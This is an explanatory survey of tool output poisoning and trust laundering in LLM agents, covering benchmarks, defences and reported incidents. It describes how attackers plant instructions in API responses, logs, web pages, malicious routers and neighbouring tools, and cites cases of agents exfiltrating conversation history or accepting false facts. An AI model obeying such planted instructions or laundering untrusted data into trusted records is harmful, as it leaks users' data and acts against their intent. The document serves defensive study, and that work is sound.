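# Poisoned tool outputs and the laundering of their origin in LLM agents

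## What are tool output poisoning and laundering?

A large language model (LLM) on its own can only produce text. An LLM agent is such a model working in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary program code carries it out, the result comes back as more text, and the model chooses again until the task is finished. Many of these actions are calls to an application programming interface (API), a service that other programs can query over a network, for instance to look up a hotel or a customer record. A tool output is whatever a call returns to the agent.

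In tool output poisoning, an attacker controls part of a tool's output and uses it to plant instructions or false facts. Laundering happens when the planted material loses its record of coming from an untrusted source, or is treated as more trustworthy than before without anyone having checked it, as later steps summarise, store or reformat it.

### One turn of the loop

The harness is the code around the model. It builds the context, which is the text the model reads, and carries out the calls the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern.

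Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel near a conference in Berlin. The harness assembles a list of items: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. Software converts the list into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of a hotel API. The harness sends the request, and the API returns perhaps forty hotels, each with a price, a description and some guest reviews. The harness adds this response to the end of the list and sends everything to the model again, including the model's reasoning from the previous step. The model might then search again, book a room, or reply to the user.

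In Codex, each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one, and the harness adds new text to the end. A guest review that enters the context at the third step is therefore still there at the thirtieth, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The review stays until the context grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The basic loop doesn't check whether a tool's response is true or who wrote it.

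Developers of conventional software settle most such questions before it runs, by choosing and vetting its components. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, contrasts this with an LLM travel agent that searches the web for Berlin hotels, finds a blog promising a corporate discount, and downloads and runs a code library the blog recommends. Nobody had vetted the blog or the library when the agent went into service.

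### One stream of tokens

User text, tool text and the model's own notes all reach the model in the same form. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one stream of tokens, which special tags divide into roles. A tool tag is supposed to mark text as external material, which the model can use but should never take instructions from.

Older computer systems separate instructions from data more firmly than LLM agents do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, cites processors that block the execution of memory reserved for data, and databases that keep a query separate from the values a user types into it. Browsers also usually record the web address a script came from, whereas a sentence in an agent's context has no comparable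 built-in record of its source.

Ye and colleagues tested how well role tags work by training simple classifiers on models' internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in five different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag, then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly tagged, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the whole conversation sat inside user tags. The scores depended on the style of the text, and the tags had little effect. This was a single conversation, but the pattern recurred in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

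The model is a poor place to record where each piece of text came from. The harness is a better place because it can match each result to the call that produced it, as long as it hasn't discarded that information.

### Terms for following data

Most of the vocabulary for tracking data is older than language models, and an office that receives post is enough to illustrate it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, such as web search, email or retrieval from the agent's own memory. A sink is a tool whose use may have security consequences, such as one that sends a message, runs code or makes a payment.

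Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from. Taint is a mark showing that data came from an untrusted source or was influenced by one, and it must be copied to anything that draws on that data. A conventional taint tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next, but a model paraphrases, so the link between a web page and a sentence written three steps later may be a matter of degree. Cai and colleagues attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each taint mark.

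A label is more general than a taint mark. It marks data with a level of trust or secrecy, and it carries over to anything derived from that data. For example, a report that quotes a confidential salary list must also be labelled confidential. Information-flow control enforces rules about which labelled data may reach which sink.

A dependency graph shows which steps used the results of which others. In the office example, it would have one arrow from the letter to the memo and another from the memo to the cheque. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph for agents in which the user's prompt and every tool call are points, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first supplied an argument for the second. In the hotel example, the booking call would have an arrow from the user's prompt, which supplied the dates, and another from the search, which supplied the hotel's identifier. The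 graph also shows a value's depth, which is the number of untrusted retrievals in a row that led to it. If the agent searched for a hotel that a web page had named, the identifier would have a depth of two.

These arrows show explicit flow, in which the content itself reaches the sink, as when a clerk copies an account number from the letter onto a cheque. In an implicit flow, the content only changes which action someone chooses. For example, the clerk reads in the letter that the usual supplier has closed, and pays another supplier whose details were already on file. The letter affects who gets the money even though none of its text appears on the cheque.

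### The classical rules

The distinction between explicit and implicit flow comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). The paper's example is a line of code that copies *c* into *b* if *a* equals 0. When the code copies *c*, information flows explicitly from *c* to *b*. Information also flows implicitly from *a* to *b*, whether or not the code copies *c*, because the final value of *b* can reveal something about *a*.

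Denning assigned each piece of data to a security class and specified which classes may flow into which. Data computed from several inputs belongs to the least upper bound of their classes, which is the lowest class that all of them may flow into. The result may enter a destination only if its class may flow into the destination's class. For example, a report that combines medical and financial records may go only where both kinds are allowed. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is, so an engineer can check the steps one at a time.

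Her examples mostly concern secrecy. For poisoned outputs the worry is integrity, whether data deserves to be relied on, and the classical treatment is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba. It lists false data among the ways in which one part of a system can sabotage another. Under its strict rule, a program may read only items at its own integrity level or above, and may write only to items at its own level or below. If information passes from item *o*₁ through program *s*₁ to item *o*₂, then

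level(*o*₂) ≤ level(*s*₁) ≤ level(*o*₁),

and the same inequality holds at every further step. Information can never finish a journey at a higher level than it started from.

An agent that obeyed the strict rule could hardly read the web. Biba's report also describes a gentler rule, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy item it has read. The program can then no longer modify anything above that level. The report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting afresh. An unenforced variant only records a "corruption level" for each item, equal to the lowest integrity of any information that could have shaped it. This is close to what agent researchers now call taint tracking.

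*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) applies the idea to agents and uses five trust levels. From least to most trusted, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, user input and system instructions. Data derived from several of these sources takes the lowest level among them.

### Instructions, false facts and tool descriptions

Some poisoned responses contain hostile instructions to do something the user never requested. This is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions are in content the agent reads, whereas in a direct injection the user types them. Other poisoned responses contain false facts, such as a wrong price or an invented safety rating.

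The difference matters for defence. A list of hotels should not contain orders, so a designer could in principle have the agent ignore any that appear in one. (The rule is harder to apply to a software manual, which consists largely of instructions that the user may well want followed.) No such rule helps against a false fact, because the agent called the API to learn facts, and a false price looks like a true one. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a small coding assistant read, through a low-trust web channel, a confident but false statement that a project had moved to a different database. The statement contained no instructions, but when the assistant's memory simply stored and retrieved what it had read, the statement changed the assistant's answer every time.

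A planted statement that the user has already approved an action falls between the two. It is worded as a fact but has the effect of granting permission, and a filter that looks for commands could let it through. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied forged approvals of this kind in coding agents.

Poisoned tool descriptions are a separate problem. A description states what a tool does and what arguments it takes, and as Bolin's account of the prompt shows, it enters the context before the agent has called anything. An outside server often supplies the description through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. An attacker who controls a description can influence which tool the agent picks and what it sends there, and a defence that inspects only tool responses would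 miss this. Yang and colleagues therefore treat it as an attack on tool discovery, separate from attacks on the data that tools return.

### Who can control a response

An attacker can get material into an API's response from several positions:

- Someone who publishes content that the API returns, such as a guest who writes a hotel review or a programmer who uploads a package with documentation. This takes no break-in. The attacker whom Cai and colleagues assume can publish web pages, send emails or add entries to shared databases, and has no access to the agent's instructions, its model or the machine it runs on.
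- The API's operator, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's servers. This attacker controls every field of every response, numbers included.
- An intermediary that relays the traffic between agent and API, and can alter responses on the way.
- Someone who can write to the database behind the API, such as an employee or a supplier with upload rights. The API then serves the false entry in good faith. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agentic AI, draws a similar line for collections of documents: some are open to anyone, like public wikis, while poisoning a closed one requires an insider.

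Yang and colleagues distinguish a "man in the middle", who compromises a channel, from a "man in the environment", who leaves the channel intact and pollutes the source it draws from. Signing responses digitally, a common safeguard, can reveal tampering by an intermediary, but it does not detect a malicious review that the operator signed and delivered unaltered with the others. A scheme that ranks signed responses as trusted will therefore trust that review too.

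The publisher's position is also easy to obtain. In the scenarios that Dabirsiaghi compares, a hostile colleague needs permission to change the project's files, while an outsider needs only to publish a new version of a package that the project uses, even indirectly, or to have the agent land on a web page.

### Laundering

Suppose one guest review claims that a hotel has closed for repairs. The agent writes in its notes that the hotel is closed. The next day it reads the notes, treats the closure as fact, and books somewhere else, though nobody has checked the claim. Trusting the note would have been justified if someone had phoned the hotel and recorded the answer. Security researchers use the term "endorsement" for such a deliberate, justified decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Laundering raises the data's trust level without that justification, which Biba's inequality rules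 out because the information ends at a higher level than it began.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, formally define laundering as a process in which a weakly supported claim passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong support, although no new observation or validated rule of inference was added. In their main example, a second language model, wrapped as a "risk expert" tool, offers a guess, and the agent's software records it as an observation, on a par with a database lookup. They argue from definitions and report no measurements, but there is a small measurement from the coding assistant. A version of its memory that limited the influence of low-trust channels completely resisted the false database claim when it came from the web, but the claim succeeded every time it arrived through a trusted tool that had taken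 in the attacker's data.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. This helps to explain the error, because a tool output can influence a decision without supporting it. A log may accurately show that the risk expert's guess led to a refusal, even if there was no evidence for the refusal.

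No single name has settled for all this, and authors have coined terms for the variants they study:

- "Memory provenance laundering", in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), means rewriting an outside observation as a memory that looks like the user's history, preference or confirmed procedure.
- "Verification-status laundering" is the term of Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, for a claim that survives while the note that it was unverified drops away. An attacker may cause this, or an ordinary summary may do it by accident.
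- "Compaction laundering", Dabirsiaghi's term, refers to the same kind of loss when a harness condenses a long conversation and untrusted text ends up attributed to the user.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) instead describes three laundering channels: an agent's summary of its own material, a trusted tool that echoes untrusted content, and manufactured corroboration. In several of these cases, nobody deliberately raises a trust level. The text loses the marking that showed it was doubtful, so the next reader trusts it.

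Chinaei's "causality laundering" is narrower and refers to a kind of leak. An agent asks to read a protected file, and the security layer's refusal reveals that the file exists. The agent then passes that fact to an outsider in a later, harmless-looking message. Because none of the file's content moved, a tracker that follows only explicit flows cannot connect the message to the refusal.

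## How do hostile instructions reach an agent through an API, and how often do they work?

An instruction planted in an API response reaches the model because the harness adds every response to the context. Whether the attack works depends on the model, the wording of the instruction, and how many tries the attacker gets. Published success rates for models tested in 2026 range from zero to above 90%, and the number of tries accounts for much of the spread.

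### Why a model may obey a response

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents, writes a model's context as

*C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩,

where *s* is the developer's standing instructions, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is everything else, such as tool outputs, web pages and memory. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places some text *x* inside one of the items in *d*. The attack succeeds if the model treats *x* as an instruction and responds in a way that violates the intent of *s* or *u*.

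Role tags should keep the three parts separate, but Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. A tool output that reads like a user's request may therefore have some of the effect of a real one.

Developers also train models to follow instructions, and many legitimate instructions arrive in tool outputs. If a user asks an agent to install a program using its manual, the agent has to follow the manual's instructions. If the user asks it to handle the requests in an inbox, it has to act on messages that other people wrote. A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's message would be safer, but it couldn't do either job. So the model has to judge whether the user would want each instruction followed, and it will sometimes judge wrongly.

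Error messages make this judgement harder because part of their purpose is to tell the caller what to do next. Suppose the hotel API rejects a booking with a message that the date must be in another format. A good agent changes the date and tries again. If an attacker controls the message and adds an extra step, the agent may take that step as part of fixing the error. The same request would look stranger in a guest review, because reviews don't normally contain instructions for making a booking.

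Structured data gives only limited protection against hostile instructions. APIs usually return named fields, such as a price, a date and a comment. A conventional program picks out the fields it needs and treats the comment as an inert string, but a model reads the comment as language. A format check can confirm that the comment is text, but does not restrict its content.

In *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026), an underwriting agent receives each loan application as one package containing the applicant's bank statement, a free-text notes field and a row of data from an outside identity-checking service. The applicant writes some of this and a third party supplies the rest. The benchmark covers 16 models and five routes of attack, with and without tags that mark the untrusted parts. A field that accepts only a number or a choice from a short list can't carry an instruction, because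 it has no room for a sentence, but its value can still be false.

### Demonstrations and real attempts

The security company Tenable found a way for outsiders to pass instructions to Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that summarises the logs of cloud systems. When software visits a website, it sends a short text called the User-Agent, which identifies the program. The visitor can set this text to anything, and the website's server typically copies it into a log. An outsider could therefore put instructions into the log just by making a request, and the assistant would read them later when it summarised the entry. Tenable points out that this takes almost no social engineering, whereas an attack through a web page usually requires someone to steer the victim's assistant to that page.

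Instructions hidden in a web page can also work. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes a test of Mozilla Tabstack, a cloud-based agent. Brave's researchers asked the agent to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions. Instead of producing the summary, the agent went to a form that the attacker controlled, filled in the user's conversation history and submitted it. In the terms of the previous section, the page was the source and the form was the sink.

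Researchers staged both of these attacks, but criminals have also tried the technique. Cloudflare reports in its *Threat report* (2026) that in March 2026 it found scripts on its own hosting platform with hidden text meant to sway the AI models that screen for abuse. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

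### Intermediaries and neighbouring tools

Unlike these attackers, an intermediary may not need to persuade a model. Many developers reach language models through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to one of several model providers. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. The router therefore sees everything in plain text, including tool results on their way to the model and the model's requested tool calls on their way back. It can alter a sensible tool call after the model has written it, so even a model that resisted every injection could not prevent the attack.

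*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) measured how often routers do this. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet the researchers owned.

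Nine routers out of 428 is about 2%. The sample leans heavily towards free services of uncertain ownership, so the figure probably overstates the risk from an established commercial provider. But two routers tried to evade detection by injecting code only under certain conditions. A router that injected nothing during testing would count as clean, so the true number in the sample could be higher than nine.

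Tools connected to the same agent can also interfere with each other. *Les Dissonances*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, calls this "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". A malicious tool first gets itself included in the agent's sequence of calls for a task. It can then collect information intended for other tools or corrupt their results. In the hotel example, a malicious currency converter might receive the search results to convert the prices, and return them with one hotel's price falsified. The agent would then book based on a false price, even though the hotel API had returned the correct one.

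The researchers built an automatic scanner and ran it on 66 tools from the repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. They found that a malicious neighbouring tool could exploit 75% of them, which does not mean that anyone had done so. The finding undermines the practice of deciding how far to trust a result based only on the API that first produced it.

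### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The early benchmarks for indirect injection appeared in 2024. *InjecAgent* ran 1,054 test cases, and an agent based on GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of them. *AgentDojo* placed agents in simulated applications for work such as email, banking and travel, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their basic design is still used. A tester pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal, plants an injection somewhere the agent will read it, and checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

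Early benchmarks came with a small set of hand-written injections, and *AutoPI* notes that most reported success rates are still based on fixed sets like these. A developer can train a model to resist those particular texts, but an attacker can write others. An adaptive attacker observes how the agent responds, revises the text and tries again. The success rate then depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, so it means little unless the tester states that number.

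*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. It tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, starting with an existing injection for each task and, if that failed, letting an automated attacker revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total. For four of the agents, the table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. An attack with an "answer" goal tries only to change what the agent tells the user, while one with a "state" goal tries to change something in an application.

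| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Answer goals, up to 64 | State goals, up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

The fixed test would have ranked GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could adapt, GPT-5.5 failed on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5. A fixed test can therefore misrank models as well as misjudge the size of the risk. The last column matters most for an agent that can send messages or spend money, and it also shows the largest differences between models. There, the attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about one task in thirteen and against Gemini 3.1 Pro on about five in six. The attacker also beat all seven agents on 284 tasks, although it worked on each agent separately. This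 suggests that some situations are difficult for current models in general.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested agents in 21 scenarios against an attacking language model that changed its approach after each response. The attacker's success rate on the first turn alone was similarly low, between 0% and 1%.

Even adaptive tests are hard to compare, because an attacker may be better at attacking some models than others. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker trained on a range of strategies, including techniques from the company's public attack competitions. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of coding and personal agents and chose places in them where any outsider could plausibly have put text. It then added an injection and replayed each recording on the model under test from that point. According to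 the report, Shade was trained against Claude models, so its results may not fairly compare Claude with other models. The agent also had to be able to achieve each goal in a single turn, so the test doesn't cover instructions that take effect much later, for instance after being carried over into a summary.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses the comparison problem with a method drawn from a study of 14 models. The method combines an adaptive attacker with tests that isolate one variable at a time.

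### What the developers report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany their models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Quoting only one of these results could therefore make the model look either immune or badly exposed.

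Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on the model in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 scored zero, and it would be odd for Opus 4.8 to be less robust, so the attacks had probably become stronger in between. The 0.41% covers only coding and an older model. Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 since June, most recently with the November release reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

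OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports its results against three versions of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, typed by the user, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter from one Sol model to the next. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, and a real agent's chance of a breach also depends on how often it encounters an attack.

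Google DeepMind described its adaptive testing in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). One attack generates candidate injections, discards those that fail and refines the promising ones until one works. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, this attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

Both Gemini models are now old. The security company PromptArmor states that its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced any successful attacks on the more recent Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. But if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other known tests it faced and was still vulnerable, as one would expect if those tests used weaker attacks.

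Independent tests across many models show worse results than the best developer figures. *INFUSE* (2026) combined 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and tested 19 models against 41,824 attacks. Greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. Filters designed to catch harmful chat messages were poor at detecting injections hidden in an agent's working environment. Strengthening the agent's instructions was the best single defence tested, but its effect on useful work varied by model.

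Results also depend on how success is judged. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs of one agent harness. The methods nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3% of runs. They differed more on partial compliance, where the agent went some way towards the attacker's goal, at 2.0% and 7.3%. Complete and partial successes together made up about 8% of runs by the first method and about 13% by the second. By the first method, tainted content reached the model in a further 21.6% of runs without producing either outcome.

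### Low rates and many calls

Suppose that each poisoned response has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that at least one of *n* poisoned responses succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2.87%, the rate for GPT-6 Sol, the probability reaches 50% after 24 poisoned responses and about 95% after 100. Most responses are harmless, but if one in a thousand is poisoned, a company whose agents make 100,000 calls in total would receive about 100 poisoned responses. The chance of at least one successful attack would again be about 95%. That is a serious risk when a single success is enough to send a payment or leak a password, even though the model resists 97% of attacks.

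The formula depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, and the published results show that this assumption can fail in both directions. With a first-attempt rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts that attacks on Opus 4.6's graphical interface would reach 79% after eight attempts, but they took 200 to reach that rate. Sonnet 5 also did better than predicted in the BrowseSafe++ tests. Its initial rate of 2.05% implies 73% after 64 attempts, but the attacker reached only 31%. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, so repeated attempts on the same scenario add less than the formula predicts.

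For GPT-5.5, by contrast, treating attempts as independent gives too low an estimate. The initial attack success rate of 0.49% implies 27% after 64 attempts, but the actual rate was 65% because the attacker learned from its failures. Attacks on an agent that meets many unrelated attackers across varied work are probably closer to independent than repeated attacks by a single persistent opponent.

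The number of poisoned responses may also understate how many chances an attack has to work, because an instruction that the model does not follow at first stays in the context and can still affect a later choice.

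## What happens when an API returns false facts, and does checking help?

A filter trained to detect planted instructions won't catch a response that contains false facts but no instructions. If a hotel API lists a €190 room at €90, an agent looking for the cheapest room will compare the prices correctly but book the wrong room, and a reviewer would find no error in its reasoning.

In experiments, agents very often accept plausible false results. A check helps if it uses evidence that the same fault has not corrupted and the agent then adopts the corrected answer. Many checks fail to meet one of these conditions.

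### Sound reasoning from a false record

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as points joined by labelled links. The graph described a large body of working software in about 42 million points, with links showing, for example, which function calls which. Agents queried it through MCP to answer programmers' questions.

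One question was whether a piece of code was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The usual protection is a function that cleans the text first. The researchers added a few false entries in which requests passed through such a function, though it did not exist in the real code. Before the change, the agent found no record of the code and replied that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it traced the recorded calls, found the cleaning function and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated, which would have been reasonable if the entries had been true.

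The paper defines the attack formally. If *G* is the graph, *T*(*G*) is what the tool returns from it and *A*(*T*(*G*)) is the agent's conclusion, the attacker replaces *G* with an altered graph *G*′ such that

*A*(*T*(*G*′)) ≠ *A*(*T*(*G*)),

while the agent's reasoning about *G*′ remains consistent. Only the data changes. The attacker leaves the model, its instructions and the tool alone, so inspecting those would reveal nothing.

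The main experiment tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each, using a direct question about whether the code was protected. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers included caveats. If those six are not counted as acceptances, its rate falls to 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%. In a second scenario, the graph listed a fake package as the latest version of a library, and the attack succeeded in all 270 trials.

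These figures depend on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis of the code's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rates may reflect hedging rather than detection of the deception, since an open-ended analysis doesn't push a model to commit the way a yes-or-no question does. An agent that must decide whether to approve a change is closer to the yes-or-no case.

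Models were also less likely to believe implausible entries. Crude entries with suspicious names fooled none of the three models tested on them. Models also mostly rejected entries that described obviously insecure code as the established pattern, with acceptance rates between 0% and 20%, because they could recognise bad code regardless of what was in the graph. The study had no human comparison group, and a security analyst who looked up the same convincing record might have believed it too.

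### Pasted text and real tool results

In some trials, the researchers pasted the same false data into the user's message. In the main experiment, the model chose to call the graph tool and received the data as the result. GPT-5.1 rejected the pasted data in every trial but accepted the tool result in every trial. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted almost everything in both forms.

A model may treat pasted text as somebody's claim and a tool result as its own observation. In a further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues varied four features of the delivery and found that the combination of the tool role with a structured data format accounted for 63% of the variation in acceptance, so the role tag alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Tests of an agent should therefore deliver the false data through a real tool call, because a model could pass a test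 that pastes the data into a chat and still fail in use.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for a code executor, a tool that runs programs. Models adopted its false results much more often when they arrived through a tool call than when a user supplied them. The two rates were similar for web search and for summaries written by another model.

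### Defences for the poisoned graph

Read-only access was the simplest defence that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues considered. Tools often connect to a database through a shared account that can write as well as read, so one session can alter records that every other agent relies on. Removing write permission from that account prevents this for every model. False data can still enter through the process that fills the database, or through an administrator's account.

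Warnings in the agent's instructions had no measurable effect. The researchers told models to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as potentially compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data.

A general prompt to reconsider the quality of the evidence changed the models' answers but did not make them more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all of the poisoned data and all of the genuine data, GPT-5-mini rejected 96.7% of each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 73.3% of each. A prompt that named the fabricated function as possibly planted worked far better, catching 97% to 100% of cases when the data came through a real tool. But a defender can write that prompt only after identifying the false entry.

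Showing the model an earlier copy of the graph revealed which functions had recently been added. But when the attacker edited an existing entry to say that the security team had reviewed it, models still accepted the claim in at least 96.6% of trials, presumably because such updates are routine.

Cross-checking worked better. The researchers gave three models a second tool that searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function did not exist. With the graph alone, all three models had accepted the claim every time. With both tools, blind trust in the graph fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 25% (two of eight trials) for GPT-5-mini. The test had only 28 valid trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. The most common response was to point out the conflict and recommend an investigation. An attacker could try to plant the function in the source code as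 well, but that change would usually have to pass code review.

The second source directly contradicted the first, which probably made the conflict easy to see. In another test, the agent could check a list of work items, which contained no sign that anyone had built the cleaning function. The agent kept its conclusion, reasoning fairly that the list doesn't track every code change. It is hard to find a similar explanation when the function is missing from the source code itself.

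### Newer models and answers they already knew

Yang, Song and colleagues tested some of the successors to the nine models in that study. They gave 14 models three kinds of tool: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor. They then altered only the part of each result that was relevant to the answer.

They measured how often the false content reached the agent's final answer, which they call the adoption rate. A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, since the purpose of a tool is to supply what the model doesn't know. They therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three tries. With plausible falsehoods, the averages were:

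| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. Resistance to false results from one tool did not carry over to another. Muse Glimmer adopted 5% of the false results from the code executor and 68% of those from web search. In a smaller version of the search test, four more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the false answers, and the override rate was between 33% and 40%.

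Errors did more damage when one step depended on another. Six models worked on 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% when the results were correct and between 20% and 26% when both steps returned false results.

In this study, unlike the one on the code graph, instructions to verify reduced adoption of false results for all three tools, and they lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. This is probably because the models had something to check against. A model can recall who Laika was or redo a multiplication, but it has no independent knowledge of a private codebase. A warning may lead an agent to use evidence it already has, but if it has none, the warning can only make it more suspicious in general.

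### The right amount on the wrong store

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for examining what happens when the correct evidence is still within the agent's reach. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The source table shows Store B, with $450,000. The tool computes this correctly, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the label, so the agent reads "Store A, $450,000".

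No error message appears, and the amount is genuine and plausible. A check that revenue is positive and within the usual range would pass. To catch the mistake, the agent has to go back to the table's rows and check which store the figure belongs to. The table never changes, so the correct answer remains available, and bad source data can't explain the agent's error.

The benchmark runs each task twice, once with clean results and once with a corrupted one. Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks. The corrupted result cut success from 99% to 67% in LangGraph, from 98% to 59% in smolagents and from 92% to 66% in AutoGen.

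Those drops understate the effect of receiving a false result, because in 14% to 26% of the runs meant to be corrupted, the agent never received one, for instance when it called a different tool. When one did arrive, the agents adopted the false answer without checking or remarking on it 38% of the time in LangGraph, 53% in smolagents and 27% in AutoGen. Success under corruption also varied by model, averaging 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49% for GPT-5.4-mini across the three frameworks on a set of 34 numerical tasks.

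### A second attempt or an instruction to verify

If an agent does better when asked to verify its answer, the cause may be the checking itself or a second tool call that returns the right result. To separate these effects, Tao and Yin compared four procedures on the same 118 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. They corrupted only the first eligible tool result, so any later call could return clean data.

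| Procedure | Success under corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
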